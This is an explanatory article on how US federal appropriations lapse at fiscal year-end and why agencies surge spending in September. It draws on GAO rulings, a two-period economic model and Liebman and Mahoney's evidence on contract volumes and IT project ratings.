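# Annual appropriations, lapsing funds and year-end spending surges in public agencies

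## What happens to public money that is not spent in time?

Legislatures pay for much of the work of public agencies through appropriations, which are laws that permit an agency to commit public money up to a stated sum, for a stated purpose and within a stated period. The usual period is one fiscal year, which for the US federal government runs from 1 October to 30 September. An agency loses the right to commit any money it has not committed by the last day, unless the legislature has given it special permission to carry that money into a later year. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, the economists Liebman and Mahoney (2013) note that American state and city agencies typically work under similar limits. They found that federal purchasing in the last week of the fiscal year was almost five times the weekly average for the rest of the year.

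A private firm that ends the year with more money than it can use can pay a dividend or buy back shares, because its shareholders own whatever is left after it has paid its bills. A public agency has no shareholders, and although taxpayers supply its money, no individual taxpayer has a right to part of its surplus. Either the agency keeps the money or the government as a whole takes it back.

The economist Michael Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that corporate managers gain power from the resources they control, so they tend to keep cash that the firm cannot invest profitably and waste it on poor projects or inefficiency. He proposed paying out this cash through dividends, share repurchases or, more reliably, debt, because unpaid creditors can take the firm to bankruptcy court.

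When an appropriation lapses, the agency loses any money it has not committed by a fixed date. A lapse is more like a company's debt payment than a dividend, because managers cannot choose to skip it. But a debt payment is a fixed sum, due however much managers have spent on other things. A lapse takes only what is left, so managers can avoid giving anything back by committing all the money before the deadline.

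### The life of a $100 appropriation

Suppose Congress appropriates $100 for an agency to repair its buildings in fiscal year 2027, which runs from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027. This gives the agency $100 of budget authority, meaning legal permission to commit public money up to that sum. According to *Appropriations Law*, the standard manual on the subject, the Treasury sets no cash aside for an appropriation and pays the government's bills from taxes and borrowing as they fall due. The manual is published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its chapter on time limits dates from 2004, and GAO's index page for the manual, *The Red Book*, still lists it as current.

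In November the agency signs a $60 contract for a new roof. Signing it creates an obligation, a binding commitment to pay, and leaves $40 of authority free. The roofer finishes in February, and the government's payment to him is an outlay. On 20 September, ten days before the deadline, the agency signs a $30 contract to replace a boiler that broke during the summer. The installer will do the work over the winter and bill the agency in March, so this outlay falls in the next fiscal year. This is allowed because only the obligation has to come before the deadline. In a 1977 case, GAO raised no objection when the Interior Department planned to buy land with one year's money and pay over as long as four years, provided that the department needed the land in that year and recorded the full price as an obligation at the start.

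The agency has found no use for the last $10, so that money lapses at the end of 30 September 2027, and the agency can no longer make new obligations with it. American lawyers usually write that the money "expires", because in older law "lapse" meant the later point at which an agency could no longer use the balance even to pay old bills.

| Date | Event | Obligated so far | Paid so far | Free for new obligations |
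|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2026 | The fiscal year begins | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| November 2026 | The agency signs the roof contract | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| February 2027 | The government pays the roofer | $60 | $60 | $40 |
| 20 September 2027 | The agency signs the boiler contract | $90 | $60 | $10 |
| End of 30 September 2027 | The last $10 lapses | $90 | $60 | $0 |
| March 2028 | The boiler bill arrives, at $33 | $93 | $93 | $0 |
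| 30 September 2032 | The account closes with $7 in it | $93 | $93 | $0 |

The $10 stays in an expired account for five more fiscal years, together with the $30 that the agency has promised the boiler installer but not yet paid. During that time the agency may use the account to pay or correct old obligations, but not to buy anything new. If the boiler comes to $33 under the terms of the original contract, the agency can record the extra $3 and pay it from the lapsed $10.

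GAO has applied that distinction strictly. The Army once ordered a fixed number of thermal viewers. After the appropriation had lapsed, the contractor found that it could build them for less than the price and offered to use the difference to supply more. The Army had needed more viewers when it signed the contract and still did, but GAO and the Army agreed that it would have to buy them with new money. In another case, the US Geological Survey ordered computer equipment late in fiscal year 1986, and thieves took it before it reached the office that had ordered it. GAO held that the Survey had to use 1987 funds for the replacement, which it ordered in 1987.

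The expired account closes on 30 September of the fifth fiscal year after the lapse, under the U.S. Code's *Procedure for appropriation accounts available for definite periods*. The agency can then no longer use any money left in it, even money it has already promised to someone. The money never left the Treasury, so although officials describe it as "returning" there, the only change is that the government loses its permission to spend $7. If the boiler installer sends a forgotten invoice in 2033, the agency has to pay it from its current appropriation for the same purpose, and such charges may not exceed 1 percent of that appropriation.

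The five-year limit is fairly recent. Between 1956 and 1990, obligated money that agencies had not paid out within two years of the lapse went into pooled "M" accounts, where it was no longer tied to a particular year and stayed available indefinitely for old obligations. Large balances built up, although agencies were required to return any excess. In 1989 GAO reported that the Air Force proposed to use more than $1 billion from expired accounts to pay for changes to its B-1B bomber contracts, which was legal at the time. Congress replaced the system in 1990 and cancelled the last "M" balances in 1993.

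### Annual, multi-year and no-year money

The $100 in the example is annual money, which is the default. Money in a regular appropriation act lasts for one fiscal year unless the act expressly provides otherwise. Multi-year money is available for new obligations for a longer fixed period, typically five years for military construction, and then lapses in the same way. No-year money does not lapse. Congress usually creates it with the words "to remain available until expended", and the agency may commit it at any time until it is gone, unless Congress takes it back or the government closes the account under a separate procedure.

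Congress can also make funds available for less than a year, though it seldom does. For fiscal year 1980 it funded emergency grants to help poor households buy heating fuel and required the agency to award them by 30 June, because it did not want the money spent on air conditioners. When a severe heat wave struck that summer, Congress made the money available for the full fiscal year and allowed it to be spent on fans.

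Most federal spending falls outside these deadlines. In Liebman and Mahoney's data from the late 2000s, mandatory programmes, such as public pensions, and interest on the debt made up 65 percent of the total, and neither is subject to the time limits of annual appropriations. Another 13 percent paid the government's own employees. Salary money does lapse, but an agency cannot easily use up a spare balance by hiring people in September, since it will have to pay them again in October. Deadlines could therefore change behaviour mainly in the purchase of goods and services, which came to $538 billion in 2009, about 15 percent of federal spending. Some of these purchases, including military construction, had longer deadlines.

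### The rules on spending near the deadline

Three sets of rules govern how an agency may use its spending authority as the year runs out. The first, informally called the Antideficiency Act, is a group of provisions in the part of federal law that deals with public money (Congressional Research Service, *Government Shutdowns*). Under these provisions, officials may not commit or spend money before Congress has appropriated it or beyond the amount appropriated, and they may not accept unpaid work for the government except in emergencies. An official who breaks these rules can be suspended without pay or dismissed and, according to GAO, fined or imprisoned. The agency must report each violation to the President and Congress, and GAO publishes the reports every year, most recently in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Antideficiency Act Reports Compilation* (2026).

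The Act affects year-end spending indirectly, since it has no provision against spending late. An official who spends $101 from a $100 appropriation risks a penalty, and one who spends only $90 loses the remaining $10, so the agency has to spend close to the full amount without exceeding it.

Apportionment is the process by which the President's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), divides each agency's appropriation by time period, by programme or by both. Its purpose is to stop agencies from running out of money too early, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Reporting on Apportionments* (2025). If OMB releases a $100 appropriation at $25 a quarter, the agency cannot spend $70 by January and then ask Congress for more. Under OMB's *Requirements for Reporting Antideficiency Act Violations* (2025), exceeding an apportionment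 is a violation in its own right, even when the agency is still well within its yearly total. Apportionment therefore restricts early spending much more than late spending. GAO suggested in 1980 that OMB and the agencies could also use it to manage spending at the end of the year.

Congress has sometimes limited year-end spending directly. It barred the Defense Department from making more than 20 percent of its fiscal 1990 obligations in the last two months of the year. An even pace would put a little under 17 percent in those months, so the cap still allowed a modest surge. GAO supported such caps as a temporary measure, but warned that they are hard to administer and may only shift the surge a few months earlier.

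The rule most relevant to late purchases is the bona fide needs rule, under which an agency may use an appropriation only for a genuine need of the period for which Congress voted it. The classic case dates from 1921, when the federal fiscal year ended on 30 June. Three days before that date, an agency ordered gasoline for delivery in monthly instalments over the following year. The Comptroller General ruled that the gasoline was a need of the following year, so the agency could not pay for it from the expiring appropriation. He contrasted it with a typewriter, which an office might need earlier in the year but not buy until late June. GAO's manual gives the example of pencils. An agency breaks the rule if it buys a truckload in September when it already has enough for several years, but not if it tops up its stock to the usual level.

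An agency may commit money as late as the last day of the fiscal year if the need is real. The agency in the $100 example may order its boiler on 20 September because the old one has already failed. The Small Business Administration made grants to advice centres on the last day of a fiscal year, although the centres would do all their work in the next one. GAO accepted the grants because the need the appropriation served was supporting the centres.

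Two disputes at the National Labor Relations Board, described in *The Bona Fide Needs Rule* (the contracting website Wifcon's copy of GAO's text, with later decisions added), show how fine the distinctions can be. In September 2006 the Board renewed seven database subscriptions with fiscal 2006 money. GAO approved five of them because they ran out on 30 September and the Board had to reorder in time to avoid a gap. It rejected the other two, which ran until the end of October. In the other dispute, the Board extended a computer support contract on 30 September 2005 for a year beginning the next day, but charged the cost to the fiscal year that was ending. When its inspector general objected, the Board offered to rewrite the contract so that the year began on 30 September. Congress lets agencies sign one-year service contracts that straddle two fiscal years, so the Board could have used the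 old money if it had drafted the contract that way originally. GAO refused to let it change the dates afterwards to use funds that had already expired.

The bona fide needs rule bars agencies from using one year's money to stockpile consumable supplies or to order services that belong wholly to the next year. It does much less to limit purchases of durable goods. An office with worn chairs has a real need for new ones in any month of the year, and nobody has to show that the chairs are worth more than the money the Treasury would save by not buying them.

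### When Congress has not voted in time

The example assumed that Congress had passed the appropriation before the year began. That is unusual. Congress is supposed to enact twelve regular appropriation acts by 1 October, and according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, a group that campaigns on the federal debt, it last met that deadline in full for fiscal year 1997. Without new appropriations the Antideficiency Act forbids most agencies to take on obligations at all, and much of the government shuts down. (Americans call this situation a "lapse in appropriations", which is a different thing from the lapse of an unspent balance.)

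Congress avoids a shutdown by passing a continuing resolution, a temporary law that generally keeps agencies running on the previous year's funding. It has passed 141 since fiscal year 1998, or about five a year, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Continuing Resolutions Were Designed to Be Stopgap Measures*. For fiscal year 2027, the House passed one on 21 July and the Senate on 8 August, well ahead of the usual last-minute vote in September, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Starts the Continuing Resolution Process Earlier Than Ever* (2026). The resolution extends fiscal 2026 funding with limited exceptions, and while it lasts the Defense Department may not start new projects, speed up production or sign new multi-year purchases, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary*.

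A continuing resolution does not extend the fiscal year, so agencies have less time to commit their money if Congress settles the full-year sums late. For fiscal 2025, Congress enacted a full-year resolution on 15 March in place of all twelve regular acts, leaving agencies six and a half months. Of the full-year resolutions since 2000 listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions*, it is the only one that covers every bill. GAO's *Defense Budget* (2026) found that several military programmes had suffered delays and higher costs under continuing resolutions. Some apparent hoarding until September may therefore just be agencies waiting for Congress.

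### Why the permission ends

Canada's fiscal year ends on 31 March, and its year-end spending rush comes in March. Liebman and Mahoney report that in 2012 the minister in charge of the Treasury Board, which oversees departmental spending, called it "March Madness". The remark is only anecdotal evidence, but it suggests that the rush follows the budget deadline rather than a seasonal pattern in government work.

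One argument for letting unspent money lapse is that it gives the legislature a chance to decide again. The first general appropriation act of the United States, in 1789, granted money "for the service of the present year". The Constitution forbids payments from the Treasury without an appropriation, and it limits army appropriations to two years. An agency whose authority runs out each September has to return to Congress, explain what it did with the last sum and ask for the next. Jensen saw a similar benefit in corporate payouts. A firm that has paid out its spare cash to shareholders must raise new capital in the market when it wants to expand, which exposes its plans to scrutiny from bankers, analysts and investors that it would avoid by using its own reserves.

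GAO's manual calls no-year money an obvious advantage to the agency but a loss of congressional control over the size of programmes from one year to the next. GAO has said that Congress should grant such money only for compelling reasons. In one case, Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration no-year money to buy aircraft, then explicitly refused a request for more the following year. The Comptroller General ruled in 1961 that the agency could keep buying aircraft with the balance of the first grant, because the refusal had not clearly withdrawn the earlier permission. If the first grant had been annual money, the purchases would have stopped when Congress refused the second request.

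## Why do agencies hold money back and then rush to spend it?

An agency that will lose its leftover money on 30 September has an obvious reason to spend it by then. It may still have money in September because its managers kept a reserve on purpose. A flu outbreak or a change in military plans can bring urgent costs in any month, and an agency that runs short cannot easily get more money before the next budget. A cautious manager therefore puts off less important purchases until most of the year's risks have passed. By then the deadline is close, so the manager spends the reserve before it lapses.

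Liebman and Mahoney built a small mathematical model of this explanation. In it, even an agency that makes no mistakes spends more at the end of the year and gets less for the money it spends then.

### The two-period model

The model divides the year into two halves. Congress gives the agency a budget, B, and the agency spends x₁ in the first half and x₂ in the second. The benefit is α₁v(x₁) in the first half and α₂v(x₂) in the second.

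The function v gives the benefit of spending a sum x when need is ordinary. It rises with x at a diminishing rate, so the tenth million adds less than the first. Liebman and Mahoney suggest two reasons for this. An agency has a fixed number of contracting staff, who can give less time to each contract in a busy period, and it may fund its most valuable projects first.

The number α measures how much good an agency can do with its money in that half of the year. An outbreak raises α for a health agency. Prices also affect α. During the recession of 2007 to 2009, many agencies found that construction cost less than they had expected.

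The agency knows α₁ when it chooses x₁, but it learns α₂ only in the second half. Until then it knows just the possible values and how likely each one is. In the first half it chooses x₁ to make this sum as large as possible:

α₁v(x₁) + E[α₂v(x₂)], subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ B

E stands for the probability-weighted average over the possible values of α₂, and the condition at the end keeps total spending within the budget. The sum has no term for leftover money because the agency gets nothing from it. Since more spending always brings some benefit, in the second half the agency spends all the money that remains, however low α₂ turns out to be.

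In Liebman and Mahoney's model, Congress values the agency's work exactly as the agency does, but it also counts the social cost of funds, λ, which is the benefit society gives up when the agency spends one more dollar. They left out agencies that like projects Congress considers useless because they saw no reason why such disagreements should be worse at the end of the year than at the start.

They proved that the agency spends more on average in the second half than in the first, and that each dollar brings less benefit in the second half. Both results require first-half spending to rise with α₁ at a diminishing rate, as it does under many standard benefit functions. The first result follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that when a curve flattens as it rises, its average height over a range of inputs is lower than its height at the average input. Uncertain needs therefore pull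 average first-half spending below half the budget. The second result follows because extra money brings diminishing returns.

In the model, spending is wasteful when αv′(x) < λ, where v′(x) is the extra benefit of one more dollar in an ordinary half-year. A wasteful purchase may still be useful, but the money would have done more good elsewhere.

### A worked example

Suppose B is 100, in millions of dollars, and v(x) is the natural logarithm of x. One more million then adds a benefit of about α/x. In each half, α is equally likely to be 0.5 (low need) or 1.5 (high need), so its average is 1.

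In the first half the agency spends until another million would do as much good now as it could expect to do later. At that point α₁/x₁ equals 1/(100 − x₁), which gives:

x₁ = 100α₁/(α₁ + 1)

The agency spends 33.3 in the first half if need is low and 60 if it is high, an average of 46.7, which leaves 53.3 on average for the second half. If α were always 1, the agency would spend 50 in each half. Low need reduces first-half spending by 16.7 from that level, while high need raises it by only 10, because the money left for the second half becomes more valuable as it runs down. An agency that knew both needs in advance would also average 50 in each half, so the gap between the halves comes from uncertainty. The two halves bring almost the same average benefit, but the second uses more money, so its benefit per million is about 13 percent lower.

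We can also work out λ, the social cost of funds, from the best budget. The agency divides any budget B in the same proportions, so one more million adds an expected benefit of 2/B. Congress does best when that benefit equals λ, so if the best budget is 100, λ is 0.02. The right amount to spend in each half is then the x at which α/x falls to 0.02, which is 25 when need is low and 75 when it is high.

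| First-half need | Second-half need | First-half spending | Second-half spending | Benefit of one more million in the second half | Right second-half spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0.0075 | 25 |
| Low | High | 33.3 | 66.7 | 0.0225 | 75 |
| High | Low | 60 | 40 | 0.0125 | 25 |
| High | High | 60 | 40 | 0.0375 | 75 |

When need is low in both halves, the agency spends 66.7 in the second half, although 25 would be right. Valued at the social cost of funds, the extra 41.7 brings benefits worth about 24.5, so the public loses about 17. The agency also wastes a little in the first half, when it spends 33.3 instead of 25. It has no reason to stop at 25, because it will spend any savings in the second half anyway. When need is high in both halves, the agency can spend only 40 in the second half, although 75 would be worthwhile.

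A split of 46.7 and 53.3 is much milder than the real surge in federal purchasing. A model with only two periods cannot produce a spike in the last week, and Liebman and Mahoney used a version with many shorter periods to match the data.

*Spending Patterns with Lapsing Budgets* (Balakrishnan, Soderstrom and West, 2007), a study of 31 US Army hospitals over five years, gives some direct evidence that managers keep reserves. Administrators appeared to stock up on drugs and other supplies towards the end of the fiscal year, and spending fell when the new year began. It fell by more than it had risen, which suggests that they were holding money in reserve as well as buying October's supplies in September. They then spent more of the reserve as the year went on and less remained uncertain. The research news service Newswise reported spending of $5.6 million in November, between $6.1 million and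 $6.9 million a month until September, and $7.7 million in September. Balakrishnan said that the hospitals were not using up money on things like furniture or computers, so a reserve does not have to lead to much waste if the agency can spend it on supplies it will use anyway.

Rob Laking, a former budget director in New Zealand, described a similar pattern there in an email discussion among public-management scholars, which Jones (2005) published as *Outyear Budgetary Consequences of Agency Cost Savings*. Departments spent cautiously at first, realised they would have money left, and hurried to invite bids from consultants in April and May, before the fiscal year ended in June.

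### Fear of a smaller budget next year

The agency in the model spends everything because it cannot keep what is left. Many officials give another reason, which is that a surplus this year would bring a smaller budget next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) analyzes centrally planned production in which the planner does not know how much a firm can produce. The planner uses this year's output to set next year's terms, so a firm that produces all it can will face a more demanding target. The firm therefore produces less, because the planner cannot make a binding promise to ignore what its output reveals. A public agency has a similar reason to hide how little money it needs. If it does its work for $90 out of a budget of $100, Congress may conclude that $90 is enough.

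The economist Martin Weitzman wrote a simple formula for such revisions in 1980, which *Monitoring Mechanisms and Budget Variances* (2025) applies to American cities. Adapted to an agency's spending, it becomes:

next budget = b × (this year's spending) + (1 − b) × (this year's budget) + a

Here b is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the strength of the ratchet, and a covers changes for other reasons, such as inflation. Suppose a is zero and the agency spends $90 of its $100. If b is 1, next year's budget is $90, so the agency loses the $10 it didn't spend again. If b is 0.2, the budget is $98.

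The agency in the two-period model already spends everything, so the ratchet could not make it spend more. The ratchet matters for officials who would otherwise give money back, perhaps because a hurried purchase is not worth the trouble. It also matters for no-year money, since Congress can cut next year's budget even when this year's balance does not lapse. But fear of a cut does not explain why the rush comes in September, because an agency could protect its budget just as well by spending everything by June.

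If agencies do fear the ratchet, Congress can learn little about their needs from what they spend. Tirole and Laffont (1988) analysed a two-period contract in which the person in charge revises the terms after seeing the first period's results. Agents of different ability tend to behave alike in the first period to avoid revealing their ability. Similarly, if one agency needs $90 and another needs $100, but both spend $100, Congress cannot tell which one needs less.

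It is harder to establish whether leftover money reduces later budgets. Steven Kelman of Harvard University asked the scholars whose replies Jones published, and none knew of an empirical study. Richard Dawe, who had managed US Navy budgets, thought that leaving money unspent would almost surely lead to a cut. Jones said that cuts followed in some cases but not others, and suspected that good relations with the people who set the budget made the difference. Fred Thompson of Willamette University thought the belief that unspent money leads to cuts might be an urban legend. For the large federal agency he knew best, Congress had enacted the next budget well before the current year's books closed, so the leftovers could not have affected it.

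Thompson's argument depends on Congress passing budgets on time, which it now rarely does. When Congress votes months into the new fiscal year, it can already see what the agency left unspent in the old one. It also looks at balances from earlier years when it sets defence budgets. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* lists cuts of $250.7 million from the Army's main operating account, $222.4 million from the Navy's and $7.3 million from the Marine Corps's, each explained only as "historical unobligated balances". Roll Call's *Members Find Billions Beneath Pentagon Couch Cushions* (2018) reports that Congress cut $492 million from the Army's personnel account for fiscal 2019 because of "historical unobligation".

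These cuts show that unspent funds can cost an agency money, but they were small. The 2026 cuts were about 0.4 percent of the Army's request, 0.3 percent of the Navy's and less than 0.1 percent of the Marine Corps's. They were also cuts to the President's request, so they do not show whether an account grew or shrank from the year before. Estimating b would also require knowing how much each service had left unspent.

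Agencies can also request extra money to offset expected cuts, so that they may still get the amount they wanted after a cut. GAO's *1994 DOD Budget* (1993) identified $6.7 billion of possible reductions in the military's operating budgets and recent appropriations, partly because too much money from earlier years remained uncommitted. It also found that the services had included an amount in their request to allow for the cuts they expected from Congress.

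Unspent money also lets critics argue that an agency has too large a budget. In 2021 Senator Bernie Sanders, then chair of the Senate Budget Committee, pointed to about $80 billion of cancelled Pentagon funds from 2013 to 2018 as a sign that the department had more money than it could use, according to Fortune (2021). That figure overstates what the Pentagon failed to commit, because cancelled funds can include money that was committed but not paid out.

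The best statistical evidence comes from local government. In *Budget Adjustments in Response to Spending Variances*, Lee and Plummer (2007) examined 1,034 Texas school districts from 1995 to 2002. When a district overspent its budget, the next budget rose by more than it fell after underspending of the same size. The 2025 study of the 50 largest US cities found a similar imbalance for revenue. A city that collected 1 percent more than budgeted raised the next year's budget by 0.59 percent, while one that collected 1 percent less lowered it by only 0.21 percent. The school district results are more direct evidence about unspent money, and they suggest that the penalty for leaving money over is smaller than the reward for overspending. The Antideficiency Act largely denies that reward to federal agencies.

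Robert Behn of Harvard argued in the same email discussion that the belief may matter more than the facts. A few stories of agencies that lost money are enough to persuade a cautious manager, and research that found no general pattern might not change the manager's mind. The belief also makes the ratchet harder to measure, because managers who fear a cut leave little unspent money for Congress to react to.

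### Other explanations for the rush

Staff procrastination, as well as reserves held against emergencies, could explain heavy spending in September. If staff procrastinate, even an agency that knew all its needs in October would rush, and the rush would include routine purchases it had always planned to make. Late contracts might go badly because staff wrote them in haste, even if the projects were worth doing. If Congress let agencies keep their unspent money, a manager with a reserve could save it for something better, but a procrastinator might just take longer. Chicago Booth Review (2013) lists such delay among the risks that Liebman and Mahoney saw in this reform.

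Agencies may also rank their projects at the start of the year and do the best ones first. The last purchases would then be the least valuable, but quality should fall gradually through the year, with no sudden drop in the final week. Ranking also gives an agency no reason to spend faster near the bottom of its list, so it cannot explain the year-end jump in spending. Low-ranked projects need not be wasteful, since even the last one may be worth its cost if Congress has chosen the budget well.

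The rush may also come from Congress's delays. The Defense Department has run on temporary funding for at least part of 45 of the last 49 fiscal years, and for an average of about four months a year from 2011 to 2025. GAO found that when temporary funding lasted more than three months, the department committed money more slowly early in the year and faster later on, especially for research and procurement. Officials described bottlenecks in contracting offices. If delays explain the surge, it should grow with the length of the delay and disappear when Congress is on time. The last week of the year accounts for about 9 percent of annual purchasing, and Liebman and Mahoney estimate that a ten-week delay, about the average from 2000 to 2009, adds only one percentage point to that share.

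Late budgets give managers another reason to hold money back. In the two-period model the agency knows B from the start, but an agency on temporary funding does not know how much it will get for the full year. Irene Rubin of Northern Illinois University, another participant in the discussion that Jones published, pointed out that governments sometimes also take money back during the year. An agency that has already committed everything may then have to send staff home without pay or cancel contracts. Managers who have been through this learn to leave some jobs unfilled and delay contracts until they are reasonably sure of their budget, even if buying earlier would have been cheaper.

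## How large is the year-end surge, and is the money spent badly?

If agencies hold reserves and lose whatever they do not use, they should spend more as the deadline approaches and get less for the money. Liebman and Mahoney tested both predictions on American data. They measured the surge with the federal register of contracts, which covers nearly all unclassified purchases. Between 2004 and 2009 it recorded 14.6 million contracts worth $2.6 trillion in 2009 prices. Although 95 percent of the contracts were for less than $100,000, those above $1 million made up 78 percent of total spending. The Defense Department accounted for 70 percent of the total.

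The last week of September accounted for 8.7 percent of the year's spending, compared with 1.9 percent if spending had been even. That was 4.9 times the average for the other weeks. The share ranged from 6.5 to 11.5 percent depending on the year. Over the six years, agencies committed about $226 billion in final weeks, about $29 billion a year more than they would have at an even pace.

The number of contracts rose much less than spending did. Only 3.5 percent of the year's contracts came in the last week, so the average contract that week was about two and a half times the usual size. Officials generally need weeks or months to prepare a large contract, so they must have planned much of this spending before the final days. A spike can also have a harmless cause. The first week of October accounted for 4 percent of the year's spending, twice an even weekly share, mainly because many leases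 and service contracts restart with the fiscal year.

### What agencies buy in the last week

Every major agency had a surge, though the size varied widely. The Transportation Department made 3.6 percent of its purchases in the last week and the State Department 20.4 percent. The size varied even more by type of purchase.

| Type of purchase | Spending, 2004–2009 | Share in September | Share in the last week |
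|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of buildings and other structures | $136 billion | 40.9% | 28.6% |
| Maintenance and repair of buildings | $72.5 billion | 34.8% | 20.1% |
| Furniture | $8 billion | 37.3% | 18.4% |
| Computer equipment | $53.7 billion | 29.2% | 14.9% |
| Professional and management services | $336 billion | 19.1% | 9.9% |
| Research and development | $309 billion | 11.3% | 5.3% |
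| Guided missiles | $38 billion | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Aircraft | $141 billion | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Medical services | $68.8 billion | 4.9% | 1.7% |
| Fuels and lubricants | $72.7 billion | 13.2% | 0.7% |
| All contracts | $2.6 trillion | 16.5% | 8.7% |

Liebman and Mahoney attribute this pattern to the rules on late purchases. An agency can repair a roof or replace its computers in almost any month, and can usually show a real need for the work at year-end. Buying next year's fuel is a textbook breach of the bona fide needs rule, and agencies bought hardly any fuel in the last week. Weapons programmes plan years ahead and often have funds that lapse later, so they have less reason to rush.

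Furniture, a common subject of stories about year-end waste, made up less than 1 percent of last-week spending, compared with about 17 percent for construction. Some construction money is available for several years, but it also lapses on 30 September of its final year, which may be why the longer deadline did not prevent the surge.

The most direct evidence that the deadline itself affects spending comes from comparing time zones. A former contracting officer on the West Coast told Liebman and Mahoney that at 9 p.m. every 30 September, when the fiscal year had just ended in the East, he got a call from the East Coast asking whether he could use some money in his remaining three hours. In the contract register, they found that small contracts signed on the last day made up a 75 percent larger share of annual spending in the Pacific time zone than in the Eastern one. They found no such gap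 for contracts above $100,000, which need more review, or for small contracts on the other days of the last week.

The gap shrinks when they allow for differences in agency, year and type of purchase. After those adjustments, a three-hour time difference adds about 1.3 percentage points to the last-day share, which averages 2.7 percent. Little money is involved, since contracts under $100,000 make up only 6 percent of federal purchasing. But neither the season nor a late budget could explain a difference between time zones on a single evening.

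### Ratings of late projects

Finding out whether money spent late in the year buys less is harder, because governments seldom rate what they buy. Liebman and Mahoney used the IT Dashboard, a public website that began rating the government's major information technology projects in 2009. They downloaded data on 761 projects in March 2010, then dropped 73 with missing data and two so large that they would have dominated the results. The remaining 686 projects, at 27 agencies, had planned spending of $130 billion. They dated each project by its first contract and found that 14 percent had started in the last week of a fiscal year.

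Each project has an overall rating from 0 to 10, which is normally the average of three scores. The cost score falls as spending departs from the plan in either direction, and the schedule score falls as the project runs late. The third score is the agency's chief information officer's judgment of the risk that the project will miss its goals. If the officer's score is lower than the average, it becomes the overall rating. For example, if a project scores 10 on both cost and schedule but the officer gives it 2 out of 5, which converts to 2.5 out of 10, the average is 7.5 but the overall rating is 2.5.

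Of the 671 projects outside the Justice Department, 94 began in the last week. About ten of these, or 10.6 percent, had ratings in the bottom two of five bands, compared with 5.7 percent of projects from the rest of the year. Poorly rated projects accounted for 48.7 percent of last-week spending but 8.6 percent of spending in the rest of the year, so some of those ten projects must have been very large.

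Liebman and Mahoney then adjusted for the year, the agency and the type of project. Weighting projects by cost, they found that those from the last week had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower rating, depending on which of these factors they included. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If an ordinary project has a 9 percent chance of falling below some rating, a last-week project would have an 18 to 36 percent chance.

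When every project counts equally, the odds of lower quality were about 1.8 times higher, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in fifty if there were no real difference. Among projects costing less than $62 million, the odds were about 1.7 times higher, but that estimate is uncertain enough that there may be no difference. The evidence for a modest drop in quality is therefore fairly broad, but the higher figures depend on a few big projects.

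The Dashboard also listed only projects that were still running. Agencies may already have cancelled the worst year-end projects and finished the best ones bought earlier in the year, which would make the true gap larger. Liebman and Mahoney used records of more than 3,800 major projects to correct for this. The estimated gap grew from 1 point to about 1.6 on the ten-point scale, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell apart.

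### Why the ratings are open to doubt

The drop in quality scores comes from the chief information officers' ratings, where last-week projects had six to seven times higher odds of a lower score. These projects had no clear disadvantage on cost or schedule. Their schedule scores were slightly better, though that estimate is very uncertain.

Liebman and Mahoney give reasons to trust the officers' scores more than the other two. An agency that misses a target can set a new one so that the project looks on time again, but an officer can take the earlier failures into account. Officers also have some reason to be accurate, since contractors will protest an unfairly low score and a high score is embarrassing if the project later fails.

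But the scores are officers' judgments, and an officer who remembers that a contract came out of the September rush may mark it down for that reason. To check this, Liebman and Mahoney compared officers who had been at their agency for more than three years with newer ones, who were less likely to remember how a project started. Both groups rated year-end projects lower. The odds of a lower rating for these projects were about 14 times higher among the long-serving officers and 3.6 times higher among the newer ones. Liebman and Mahoney treat these results as similar, which is defensible because both estimates are imprecise. Still, the effect is larger among the officers most likely to remember the rush, as it would be if memory had biased the scores.

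The ratings also measure something narrower than waste. The officers judged whether a project would reach its goals, so a computer system that works well but that the agency hardly needed could still be rated highly. The ratings could miss the kind of waste that the two-period model describes. They also cover only one type of purchase, and the study has no comparable scores for construction, where the surge is largest.

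### Testing the rival explanations

Bad projects might cluster in September, whatever the budget rules, if the staff who put off their work also write bad contracts. Liebman and Mahoney therefore compared projects from the same contracting office. They could identify the office for 275 projects, and offices averaged about four contracting specialists. Within an office, projects from the last week of the fiscal year scored about 0.8 points lower than others when each project counted equally. Weighted by cost, the gap was about 0.7 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

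This makes it less likely that weak offices explain the drop. It does not rule out procrastination, because a good office can also put off its work and then rush.

The drop in quality might also come from agencies working through a fixed list of projects, best first. Liebman and Mahoney argue that this would give no reason for the last week to be less predictable than other weeks. Under their own explanation it should be, because an agency has a lot left to spend after a quiet year and little after a difficult one. They found that the last week's share of an agency's spending had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5.9 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for other weeks. Project ratings also varied more in the last week.

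The spending part of this test is weak because the last week's share is about five times as large as the share in other weeks, and larger quantities usually vary more in absolute terms. The Justice Department is better evidence against the idea of a fixed list, because it can keep some unspent IT money and had only a small year-end surge in IT purchases.

Year-end contracts show signs of haste. Liebman and Mahoney found that the share of spending on competitive contracts with only one bidder was 1.7 percentage points higher in the last week of the fiscal year, against an average of 20 percent. Contracts that reimburse a supplier's costs, which often need extra approval, became less common. Contracts that pay by the hour, which officials often use when they lack time to specify the work exactly, became slightly more common. Contracts awarded without competition were no more common than usual.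 These patterns fit a shortage of time, but Liebman and Mahoney could not tell how much of the drop in quality came from hurry and how much from low-priority purchases.

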